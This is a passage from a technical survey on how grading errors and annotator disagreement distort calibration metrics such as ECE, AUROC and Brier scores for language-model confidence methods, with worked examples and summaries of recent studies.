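| Method | Confidence | ECE at accuracy 0.5 | ECE at accuracy 0.4 |
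|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Token, bare context | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Token, original context | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the bare context, the two methods start equal and end 0.2 apart. In the original context, both get worse by 0.1, so the difference between them stays at 0.1.

The real data follow this pattern. In the bare context, average token confidence was below accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations, while verbalized confidence was above it in all 15. As measured accuracy fell, it therefore moved closer to token confidence and further from verbalized confidence, and the comparison shifted in favor of token confidence every time. For three models on SciQ, the shift reversed which method had the lower ECE. In the original context, both kinds of confidence were above accuracy.

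The size of the shift also fits the limit on wrong labels. Every answer that passes exact match also passes the main rule, so the two rules disagreed on 10.6% of answers on average. The ECE gap could therefore change by at most 0.212, and in the bare context the change was close to that maximum.

In the bare context, the choice of ECE estimator mattered much less than the grading rule. Replacing ten-bin ECE with any of three estimators that don't use fixed bins changed the gap by 0.027 or less on average. In the original context, the estimators changed it by 0.004 to 0.010, about as little as the grading rule did. Changing the context had the largest effect, 0.287. An evaluator with a poor grading rule may therefore gain more from improving it than from refining the estimator.

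AUROC, which uses only the order of the confidences, changed less with the grading rule, by an average of 0.033 and 0.027 in the two contexts. Kim and Kang recommend that evaluators report their grading rule.

Kim and Kang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which rule was closer to the truth.

### Reporting the direction of the error

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it can't show on its own whether false rejections have raised or lowered it. Suppose the measured ECE is 0.05 and the grader's only errors are false rejections, which affect 4% of all answers. The true ECE is about 0.01 if the model looks overconfident at every confidence level, and about 0.09 if it looks underconfident at every level.

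The **signed gap** is measured accuracy minus mean confidence. It is negative for a model that is overconfident on average and positive for one that is underconfident. Lane lists it as expected signed calibration error, which is the formula for binned ECE without the absolute values, so the total is the same for any choice of bins. Wrong labels raise the signed gap by the share of all answers that the grader wrongly accepts and lower it by the share that it wrongly rejects.

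Without the signed gap, readers can get the direction of miscalibration wrong. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a published model called Laya, whose documentation gave an ECE of 0.213 and read as a warning about overconfidence. In the test, mean confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767, so the model was underconfident by 0.214. It was underconfident in every bin, so binned ECE was also 0.214 under all four binning rules tried.

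Strict grading can make an underconfident model look overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports mean confidence minus accuracy alongside ECE for 11 models. Averaged over all the question sets, the models had a confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but most were underconfident on the easiest sets. These tests didn't require free-form grading, but if they had, a strict grader could have hidden the underconfidence. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.85, a model that is right 95% of the time and has a confidence of 85% gets a measured accuracy of 81%, so it looks overconfident.

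The signed gap can't replace ECE, because overconfidence in one range can cancel underconfidence in another. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore recommends using the two together. They also give the split into overconfident and underconfident parts that Berta and colleagues estimate with V-ECE:

overconfident part = (ECE − signed gap)/2

underconfident part = (ECE + signed gap)/2

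For the calibrated model with the strict grader, the ECE is 0.07 and the signed gap is −0.05, so the two parts are 0.06 and 0.01. Both come entirely from label errors, with false rejections producing the 0.06 and false acceptances the 0.01.

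## Can grading errors reverse which confidence method looks best?

Grading errors can make the worse of two confidence methods look better, even when an evaluator tests both on the same answers. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the methods' confidence, AUROC still ranks the methods correctly on average, but it can rank them incorrectly if something like answer length affects both the errors and the confidence. The Brier score and ECE can rank them incorrectly in either case.

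### Random errors shrink differences in AUROC

AUROC compares a random answer labeled correct with a random answer labeled wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and the grader flips each label at random with probability p. If A is the AUROC with correct labels, there are three kinds of pairs:

- In (1 − p)² of the pairs, both labels are right, so the answer labeled correct has the higher confidence with probability A.
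- In p² of the pairs, both labels are wrong, so the probability is 1 − A.
- In the other 2p(1 − p), one label is wrong. Both answers are then really correct or both really wrong, so the probability is ½.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = A × (1 − 2p) + p

a formula that Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. If 10% of labels flip, AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 become 0.78 and 0.70. Both scores move toward 0.5, but the better method stays ahead.

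Real graders don't flip all labels at the same rate, and the share of correct answers is rarely one half. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give a more general formula, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u + v − 1) × (A − 0.5)

where u is the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct, and v is the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) contains an equivalent result for training classifiers on wrong labels. The factor u + v − 1 is the same for every confidence method and is positive for any grader that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The order of the methods therefore survives, provided that the grader's error rates among correct answers and among wrong answers don't vary with any method's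 confidence.

The strict grader from the previous section accepts 85% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, the factor is about 0.71, so AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 become 0.75 and 0.68. The gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, and the evaluator needs about twice as many answers to detect it with the same certainty.

### Errors that share a cause with confidence

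If a grader is more likely to wrongly accept answers when a method's confidence is high, or to wrongly reject them when it is low, the method's measured AUROC tends to be too high. The opposite pattern makes it too low. The distortion differs between methods, so it can change their ranking.

For example, suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 60% of each group are correct. Method 1 gives short answers a confidence of 0.9 and long ones 0.5. Its AUROC is 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Method 2 ignores length and has an AUROC of 0.65. The grader rejects half of the correct long answers and makes no other mistakes.

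The grader labels 30 short and 15 long answers correct, and 20 short and 35 long answers wrong. In 42% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the answer labeled correct is short and the one labeled wrong is long, so Method 1 ranks them in the same order as the labels. In another 45%, both answers have the same length and tie. With ties counted as half, Method 1's AUROC is now 0.65. Method 2's AUROC falls to 0.61 because the grading errors are random with respect to its confidence scores, so Method 1 now scores higher even though it is useless and Method 2 is useful.

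Answer length is a plausible shared cause of low confidence and low grades, since extra words lower both an answer's total token probability and its word-overlap score. Santilli and colleagues point out that an unusual word may also lower both the model's token confidence and the answer's overlap with the reference.

### Eight confidence methods under seven graders

To test how much grading errors matter in practice, Santilli and colleagues asked four models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA in one brief but complete sentence. They then computed the AUROC of eight confidence methods with seven graders, keeping the answers and confidences fixed. The graders included word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, similarity scores from embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning), and two AI judges: a prompted 72-billion-parameter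 Qwen model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts.

The ranking of the confidence methods depended on the grader. The relative positions of whole-answer probability, perplexity (its length-adjusted counterpart) and trained classifiers changed most.

To see which graders to trust, the researchers collected four human labels for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The two AI judges agreed most closely with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in the same order. These three graders also gave the most consistent rankings of the confidence methods. The annotators judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference and weren't allowed to use outside knowledge, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the references.

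Agreement with people depended heavily on the cut-off for the usual version of ROUGE-L, which also penalizes extra words, and for SentenceBERT, an embedding score. The best cut-off varied between datasets, and a poor one could give nearly every answer the same label. Earlier evaluations had used ROUGE-L cut-offs from 0.1 to 1. With a one-word reference, a cut-off of 0.1 accepts correct answers of up to 19 words, while 0.5 accepts only those of up to 3. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) also includes a plot in which the order of confidence methods changes as the cut-off for correctness rises.

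Santilli and colleagues included answer length as a baseline, counting longer answers as less certain. The baseline was competitive with the real confidence methods under word-overlap and embedding graders but ranked last under the AI judges. *The Illusion of Progress* found a similar drop for length after replacing ROUGE with an AI judge.

ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty, but it accepts "Charles Dickens, not George Eliot" when the reference is "George Eliot", and it accepts any list of guesses that includes the reference. A confidence method that is sensitive to such lists could therefore get a misleading score.

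### Picking a favorable grader

Researchers who can choose among several graders can also make a method look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three on sets of questions and answers. They compared the average result from several AI judges with the result from whichever grader and settings favored the method most:

| Method | Top-three frequency, average of AI judges | Top-three frequency, most favorable grader |
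|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Probability of the whole answer (G-NLL) | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Token probabilities weighted by relevance (TokenSAR) | 0.062 | 0.062 |

The increase for perplexity may be partly due to a change in which tests were included. The frequencies in the first column are multiples of 1/16, but 0.444 is 4/9, so the favorable grader was probably used on fewer combinations of model and dataset.

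Even with the AI judges, answer length had a top-three frequency of 0.312, compared with an average of 3/14, or 0.21, across the 14 methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest that models may write longer answers when they don't know something, which would make length a real sign of error. Santilli and colleagues required models to answer in one brief sentence, which may have removed much of this signal. A confidence method that depends on length isn't necessarily wrong, but we can't measure its usefulness with a grader that also depends on length.

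Software details can matter as much as the choice of grader. The standard implementation of BLEU, another word-overlap score, returns zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Most references in these datasets have only one or two words, so almost every answer is graded as wrong.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend grading the answers with several AI judges that differ in model, prompt and sampling temperature. The evaluator computes an AUROC from each judge's labels and averages the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC can reach 0.04, which gives a 95% range of about ±0.08. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduces it little further.

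Those standard deviations measure only how much the judges differ from one another, and averaging doesn't remove errors they share. Disagreement among judges can also help locate bad questions. Most of the 15 TriviaQA questions with the greatest disagreement had obvious faults in their labels. One asked which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the reference list held names for the Scottish county of Sutherland.

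Another option is to use tasks that a program can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests, and writing tasks with rules such as a required word count. On the writing tasks, AI judges mostly failed to reproduce the exact check's ranking of confidence methods. Only the largest judges with a prompt adapted to the task came close. However, the best methods differed between types of task, so a ranking from programming problems may not apply to factual questions.

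### The best methods can lose the most

Ilia and Aziz compared rankings of seven confidence methods based on automatic graders with rankings based on human labels. They used 12 combinations of model and question set, with 100 answers in each. They classed graders as good if their F1 score was above 0.7 and bad if it was below 0.3. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted.

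With good graders, the method that was best according to human labels had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 out of 7. With bad graders, its average rank fell as low as 6.4. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the best and worst methods almost swapped places. According to human labels, the best was semantic confidence (the rate at which other sampled answers don't contradict the one given) and the worst was entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers). With bad graders, semantic confidence had an average rank of 6.3 and entropy had an average rank of 1.3.

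Even good graders could distort the scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and 0.81 on average with good graders, while the worst method fell only from 0.69 to 0.62. Random errors would also lower the best method's score more, because they pull every score toward 0.5, but they wouldn't systematically change the order. The changes in rank therefore suggest that the grading errors are related to confidence, although even the ranking based on human labels is uncertain with only 100 answers.

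A grader's F1 score predicted only roughly how closely its ranking of the methods would match the human one. Even graders with F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9 differed noticeably. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise checking a grader by computing each method's AUROC on a sample of answers, once with the grader's labels and once with human labels. The result applies only to the confidence methods and type of question tested.

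### Which errors shift a Brier comparison

For the Brier score, Feng and colleagues give an exact formula for how much each grading error shifts a comparison. Suppose two rules for assigning confidence give the same answer confidences p and q. Let y be the human label and s the grader's label or score. With the grader's label, the difference between the two squared errors is

(p − s)² − (q − s)² = p² − q² − 2s(p − q)

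With the human label, it is

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = p² − q² − 2y(p − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

shift = −2(p − q)(s − y)

The shift in the overall comparison is the average of this quantity over all answers. A negative shift favors the first rule, because a lower Brier score is better. Each grading error shifts the comparison in proportion to the difference between the two rules' confidences in that answer. If the rules give an answer the same confidence, mislabeling it doesn't affect the comparison, so having a person check its label can't change which rule scores better.

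In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule gives a correct answer a confidence of 0.72 and another gives it 1.00. When the answer is graded correctly, the first rule's squared error is higher by 0.08. If exact match wrongly rejects the answer, the first rule's squared error is instead lower by 0.48. The shift is −2 times the difference in confidence (−0.28) times the change in the label (−1), which equals −0.56. Wrongly rejecting a correct answer always favors the less confident rule, and wrongly accepting a wrong answer favors the more confident one.

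These effects don't average out even when the errors are random. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. One rule gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and another gives every answer 0.9. With correct labels, the second rule's Brier score is better by 0.03. The strict grader lowers measured accuracy to 0.69, which makes the first rule look better by 0.036. AUROC is 0.5 for both rules under either set of labels. In the comparison by Kim and Kang, changing the grading rule likewise shifted ECE differences far more than AUROC when token confidence was low.

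Grading errors can shift a comparison more when two methods disagree about which answers are doubtful. Chen and colleagues listed the 10% of answers that each of three common methods rated most uncertain on QASC, a set of science questions. For each pair of methods, only 8% to 22% of the answers on at least one of the two lists were on both.

### A choice that human labels reversed

Feng and colleagues examined what happens when an evaluator uses exact match to choose a confidence rule. They took 100 questions each from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, set aside 55 that they had already used in development, and had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B answer the rest. The candidate rules were:

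- raw confidence, either verbalized or, for Qwen, computed from token probabilities
- a recalibrated version of that confidence, using an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or isotonic regression
- one constant confidence for every answer

They used exact-match labels to fit the recalibration curves on 107 questions and to choose the rule with the lowest Brier score on another 48. They chose separately for each of the six combinations of model and dataset, selecting a recalibrated rule in four and the constant in two. They fixed these choices before two annotators labeled the answers to the remaining 90 questions. Excluding refusals and two undecidable cases left 141 answers, of which 115 were correct.

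Exact-match grading rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 better than raw verbalized confidence when scored with the exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when scored with the human labels.

The formula accounts for the whole change of 0.342. All 48 errors were correct answers marked wrong, so the change is twice the share of mislabeled answers (48/141) times the average difference in confidence on them. The chosen rules must therefore have given these answers about 0.50 less confidence, on average, than the model had stated.

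A system that shows only answers above a confidence threshold would withhold many correct ones under the chosen rules. The figures below compare those rules with raw confidence, per 100 answers:

| Threshold | Fewer correct answers accepted | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 57.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 56.7 | 7.8 |

About 82 of every 100 answers were correct, so at a threshold of 0.8 the chosen rules withheld about 70% of all correct answers that raw confidence would have let through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if accepting a wrong answer loses four times as much as accepting a correct one gains. With that weighting, the chosen rules lost a net 26 points per 100 answers. At 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a correct one gains, they gained 13.5 points, but the 95%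 interval ran from −27 to 62.

Lowering the threshold for the chosen rules doesn't fully fix the problem. When Feng and colleagues lowered it until these rules accepted as many answers as raw confidence did, the rules accepted 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for raw confidence.

The experiment used exact-match labels both to fit the recalibration curves and to choose between rules, so its result combines the harm from label errors in both steps. The harm might be smaller for an evaluator who already had well-fitted rules and used exact match only to compare them.

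A repeat on 255 new questions gave a weaker result. This time the researchers chose one rule for all the combinations, and exact match led to the isotonic version. On 144 test answers, that version looked 0.121 better than raw confidence under exact match but was 0.017 worse under human labels (interval −0.031 to 0.060). The interval excludes zero only if the 32 refusals count as failures. Exact match clearly exaggerated the benefit of recalibration again, but this test doesn't establish that it led to the worse choice.

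### Do AI judges solve the problem?

Grading with AI judges instead of human labels changed which confidence method looked best in the repeat, but not in the pilot. On the 193 pilot answers, raw confidence looked best under the human labels and under all three AI judges that saw only the references, while an isotonic rule looked best under exact match, token F1 and containment. On the 144 answers from the repeat, a recalibrated rule looked best under all three judges, although raw confidence was again slightly ahead under the human labels.

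Missing references explain part of this. On the 134 answers from the repeat that every grader could score, raw confidence did better than each of the three other rules by 0.020 to 0.026 under human labels. Exact match reversed all three comparisons. Judges given only the references corrected none of these reversals, while judges also given cards with relevant facts corrected all three. An AI assistant compiled most of the cards from public sources, and no person checked them.

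FactForm, the grader that looks up evidence, also ranked raw confidence first in both tests, but Feng and colleagues had used these answers to develop it. On the 998 newer EVOUNA answers, it did no better than the three AI judges, and all four ranked the isotonic rule first. Human labels ranked Platt scaling first, but only 0.002 ahead of the isotonic rule. Exact match and token F1 ranked the constant first, although it was 0.042 worse than the best rule. The AI judges avoided that worst choice, but there is still little evidence that looking up facts leads to a better choice of rule.

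A judge's overall error rate doesn't show whether its scores will favor the right confidence method, because it also matters which answers it misgrades. Scores from one DeepSeek judge with a five-point scale favored the wrong method for Qwen's TriviaQA answers in every run. Feng and colleagues then shuffled those scores among answers with the same human label, model and dataset, which kept the number and size of the errors but moved them to different answers. The shuffled scores favored the wrong method in only 8.2% of the shuffles.

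An AI judge's errors may also be correlated with a method's confidence scores. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that AI judges are biased against answers containing words that express doubt. Human judges were almost unaffected, with an accuracy of 87.0% on answers with hedging and 87.3% on answers without it. If a model also states lower confidence when it hedges, an AI judge will wrongly reject correct answers more often when the stated confidence is low. Verbalized confidence would then look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it is.

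The risk is greater when the model that judges the answers also supplies the confidence, by estimating how likely each answer is to be true. The same factual error can then raise the confidence in a wrong answer and lead the judge to accept it. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate a method's score, but expect the effect to be limited when the judge makes few errors. Giving the judge reference answers should also reduce the effect, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that judges sometimes rely on their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference.

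Classifiers trained to predict correctness can have a similar advantage. A classifier trained on one judge's labels may also learn that judge's mistakes, and then score higher for predicting them if the same judge grades the test. To avoid this, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses a Qwen judge for the training labels and a Llama judge for the test labels, although a missing reference can still cause both judges to grade incorrectly.

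Judges can also favor answers from their own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats this preference as overconfidence on one group of comparisons and uses human preferences to correct it. The method adjusts the judge's confidence within many groups at once, such as comparisons in which only one answer comes from the judge's family. The paper tests only judges that choose the better of two answers, so its results don't show how large the bias is when a judge labels single answers correct or incorrect.

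If a judge were equally lenient toward all wrong answers from models in its own family, AUROC would still rank confidence methods for one model in the right order on average, but the Brier score would shift in favor of the more confident method. Comparisons between models from different families would be at greater risk of reversal, because the judge would accept more wrong answers from one model than from the other, which could hide that model's overconfidence.

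## What should calibration mean when informed people disagree about the right answer?

Calling a label wrong assumes the question has one right answer. When competent people disagree about the answer, an evaluator has to decide what a model's confidence should predict.

Suppose 100 annotators answer a question, with 70 choosing A and 30 choosing B. If A is right and the other 30 misread the question, the ideal confidence in A is 1. If the question is open to interpretation, the ideal confidence depends on what the model is predicting. It should be 0.7 if the model is predicting the answer of one random annotator, but near 1 if it is predicting the majority's choice, since another 100 annotators would almost certainly favor A too. The votes are the same in every case, so they can't show which confidence is right.

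Benchmarks usually keep only the voted label, the one that most annotators chose. If 70% of all potential annotators prefer A, a single annotator picks A with probability 0.70. The majority picks A with probability 0.78 on a panel of three, 0.84 on a panel of five, and almost 1 on a panel of 100. The ideal confidence in the voted label therefore rises with the number of annotators, even though the question and people's opinions stay the same.

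### Separating mistakes from real disagreement

Much of the research on disagreement uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. One item in ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, pairs the text "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" with the statement "The woman is sewing." Of the 100 annotators, 35 said that the statement follows from the text, 34 that it contradicts it, and 31 that it does neither.

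*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of this disagreement consists of mistakes. Four annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had given it later rejected all their own reasons for it.

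By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but items still had 1.50 labels on average, down from 1.76. So most of the disagreement did not come from carelessness, at least on items chosen for ChaosNLI because earlier annotators were divided.

The line between a labeling error and a legitimate disagreement isn't always clear. In one example, a text says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three annotators accepted the reason given for it. Statistical methods can estimate each annotator's error rate from the votes if a question has one true answer, but on an item like this they would treat a defensible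 minority view as a mistake.

### Why a perfect predictor of opinion gets a bad ECE

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical oracle that knows how people vote on every item and gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But when people split 70 to 30 on an item, its confidence is 0.7, so it looks underconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) equals 1 minus its average confidence. The oracle could reach an ECE of zero only by giving every majority answer a confidence of 1, which would misrepresent people's opinions.

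As a forecaster of votes by large panels, the oracle really is underconfident, so the formula for ECE isn't at fault. Baan and colleagues object to the target. They want a model's probabilities to match the human vote shares on each item, and propose three measures of how closely they do:

- **Entropy error** is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus that of the vote shares. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers.
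- **Ranking score** is the share of items on which the model puts all the answers in the same order as people do.
- **Distribution error** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares.

Suppose people's votes split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three answers, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. The model ranks the answers in the same order as people do. Its entropy is 0.39 and theirs is 0.80, so the entropy error is −0.42 and the model is too decisive. The distribution error is ½(0.20 + 0.13 + 0.07) = 0.20. Only the distribution error requires the model's probabilities to match the vote shares. A model that gave 0.7 to a different answer could still have an entropy error of zero, and the ranking score ignores the size of the probabilities.

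Baan and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task, on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items. They also recalibrated it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
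| Accuracy against voted labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against voted labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by about four-fifths but its distribution error by only about 15%. It left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer that the model matched almost exactly. The researchers chose the temperature on the test items themselves, so RoBERTa's ECE of 0.03 after scaling is a best case. The oracle's ECE would be lower on an ordinary dataset, where people agree more often.

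Matching the vote shares on every item is a stricter requirement than calibration. Suppose a model gives answer A a confidence of 0.7 on each of two questions, and 90% of annotators choose A on one and 50% on the other. Across both questions, a random annotator chooses A 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated, but its distribution error is 0.2 on each question.

### Keeping ECE and drawing labels from the annotators

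Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism of labels set by vote but keep expected calibration error (ECE). They draw one label at random from each item's annotator votes, compute ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and average the scores over 100 repetitions. If annotators split 70 to 30 in favor of answer A, A counts as correct in about 70 of the 100 draws, so the ideal confidence in A is 0.7. They argue that this distribution-based ECE reflects what users experience when they compare a model's answer with one person's judgment.

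Their toy test shows how far the two kinds of ECE can diverge. The data form three clusters of points. Annotators agree on the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% choose class 1 and 30% choose class 2, so the voted label there is always class 1. Tao and colleagues trained a small neural network on the voted labels and recalibrated it on voted labels in three ways:

| Recalibration | ECE against voted labels | Distribution-based ECE |
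|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Each method improved the usual score but made the model worse at predicting a random annotator. The fitted temperature of 0.62 pushed confidence in the middle cluster toward 1, although only 70% of annotators chose class 1 there. If the clusters are equally large, full confidence in the middle one gives an error of 0.3 on a third of the points, or 0.1 overall, which is close to the measured values.

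Tao and colleagues also prove two propositions about errors on individual items. The first concerns a group of disputed items on which a share q of annotators chose the voted label, and it assumes that the model already gives that label a probability above q. More confidence in the voted label always improves the fit to voted labels, so a temperature fitted to them is lower than one fitted to the vote shares, and the model remains too confident.

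According to the other proposition, the expected error of a model recalibrated on voted labels never falls, and usually rises, as the annotators' votes become more spread out, measured by entropy. The proof assumes that the model's confidence is unrelated to this entropy and that the majority's share falls as entropy rises. Both assumptions can fail:

- A good model should be less confident on disputed items. Tao and colleagues write that this would only strengthen their result, but the error is confidence minus the majority's share, so lower confidence shrinks it.
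- With three possible answers, votes of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a higher entropy than votes of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, yet the majority is larger.

Even so, the error did rise with entropy in all three combinations of dataset and model that they plotted.

They then tested recalibration on two datasets with real annotations, ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The figures are distribution-based ECEs for one model on each:

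| Recalibration | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Temperature fitted to voted labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Temperature fitted to vote shares | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| Temperature fitted to one random annotator's label per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| Temperature fitted to softened voted labels | 1.57% | 4.16% |

Unlike in the toy test, recalibrating on voted labels helped. Both models were so overconfident that fitting to voted labels still gave a temperature above 1, but it was too low (2.03 on CIFAR-10H, compared with 3.18 for vote shares). A much more flexible method fitted to voted labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling, with errors of 4.46% and 11.55%, so the remaining error came from the labels and not from the simplicity of temperature scaling.

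One random annotator's label per item worked as well as the full vote shares, because individual differences average out over thousands of items. A benchmark's creators could therefore ask a different person about each item instead of collecting several votes per item. The method in the last row needs no individual votes. It moves some of each voted label's weight to the other answers, in proportion to the model's average uncertainty. This works only if the model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement, and on one set of skin-lesion images it barely helped, lowering the ECE from 17.04% to 15.49%.

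The scores near 3% on ChaosNLI may be due entirely to chance. The test half holds about 1,550 items, and a perfectly calibrated model would score about 2% to 3% on it by chance if its confidences were spread evenly over seven to ten bins. Averaging over 100 draws doesn't remove this error, because every draw has its own chance gaps between confidence and accuracy.

Vote shares are a sensible target when the question is about meaning or opinion. They are less convincing for skin lesions, which Tao and colleagues, using simulated annotators, also treat as ambiguous. A biopsy can show whether a lesion is malignant, regardless of how dermatologists vote. If 70% of them say "benign", a confidence of 0.7 is right for predicting a colleague's opinion, but the patient needs the probability of cancer, which may be far from 30%.

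*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on people's vote shares reflect human uncertainty better than models trained on single labels. But it points out that earlier studies credited vote shares with accuracy gains that may have come from correcting wrong labels.

### What a few annotators per item can show

ChaosNLI is unusual in having 100 labels per item. Most language datasets have three to five, as Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) note in *Crowd-Calibrator*. With so few labels, the measured share of annotators who chose each answer can be far from the true share, so even a model that predicts the true shares exactly can appear to be wrong.

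Take a question on which 70% of people would choose A. The table gives the expected distribution error of a model that correctly gives A a probability of 0.7 and of one that gives it 1:

| Annotators | Model with probability 0.7 | Model with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Distribution error measures how far a model's probabilities are from the annotators' vote shares. It is a proper scoring rule, as Baan and colleagues describe it, only if the vote shares are known almost exactly. With one annotator per item, an overconfident model gets a better score than a model that predicts the true shares. With three to five annotators, even a model that predicts the true shares would have an error on items where people disagree close to the 0.26 that RoBERTa got with 100 annotators.

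For squared differences, the correction for a bin's squared gap also works for the raters of a single item, as Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021) show in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* for medical images. If n raters label an item, a share s of them choose a given answer, and the model gives it probability p, the corrected squared difference is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Suppose again that p and the true share are both 0.7, and there are two raters. They both choose A with probability 0.49, split with probability 0.42 and both choose B with probability 0.09. The average of (s − p)² is 0.105, even though the model is perfect. The second term is 0.25 when the raters split and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.105, and subtracting it gives zero on average. In simulations with a perfect model and two or five labels per item, only the corrected estimates were close to zero.

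The correction needs at least two raters per item, since one label can't show whether people disagree. Calibration within bins can be estimated from one random annotator's label per item, because each bin averages over many items. These labels can show whether a confidence of 0.7 means 70% agreement on average, but not whether it does on each question.

Mimori and colleagues also separate two reasons why a model might give A a probability of 0.5. People may be evenly split, or they may all agree while the model doesn't know on what. For each image their method estimates a number α, which is high if raters are likely to be split as the model's probabilities suggest. The probability that two raters disagree is then

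α/(α + 1) × (1 − Σ p²)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, this gives 0.45 if α is 9 and 0.10 if α is 0.25. The same number determines how much one expert's opinion should change the prediction. If an expert chooses A, its probability rises from 0.5 to only 0.55 when α is 9, but to 0.90 when α is 0.25.

The method was tested on more than 90,000 images of blood cells. An average of 5.67 medical technologists had sorted each image into one of 22 types. Combined with temperature scaling, the method reduced the RMS calibration error of the predicted disagreement from 0.066 to 0.026. It treats all raters as equally skilled, so if some make more mistakes than others, it counts their mistakes as disagreement.

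### Several valid answers

Some free-form questions have several right answers, and a model should have confidence near 1 in each, even if it splits its token probability among them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that methods for measuring uncertainty often rated correct answers as more uncertain when a question had several right answers than when it had one, which made those correct answers harder to tell from wrong ones.

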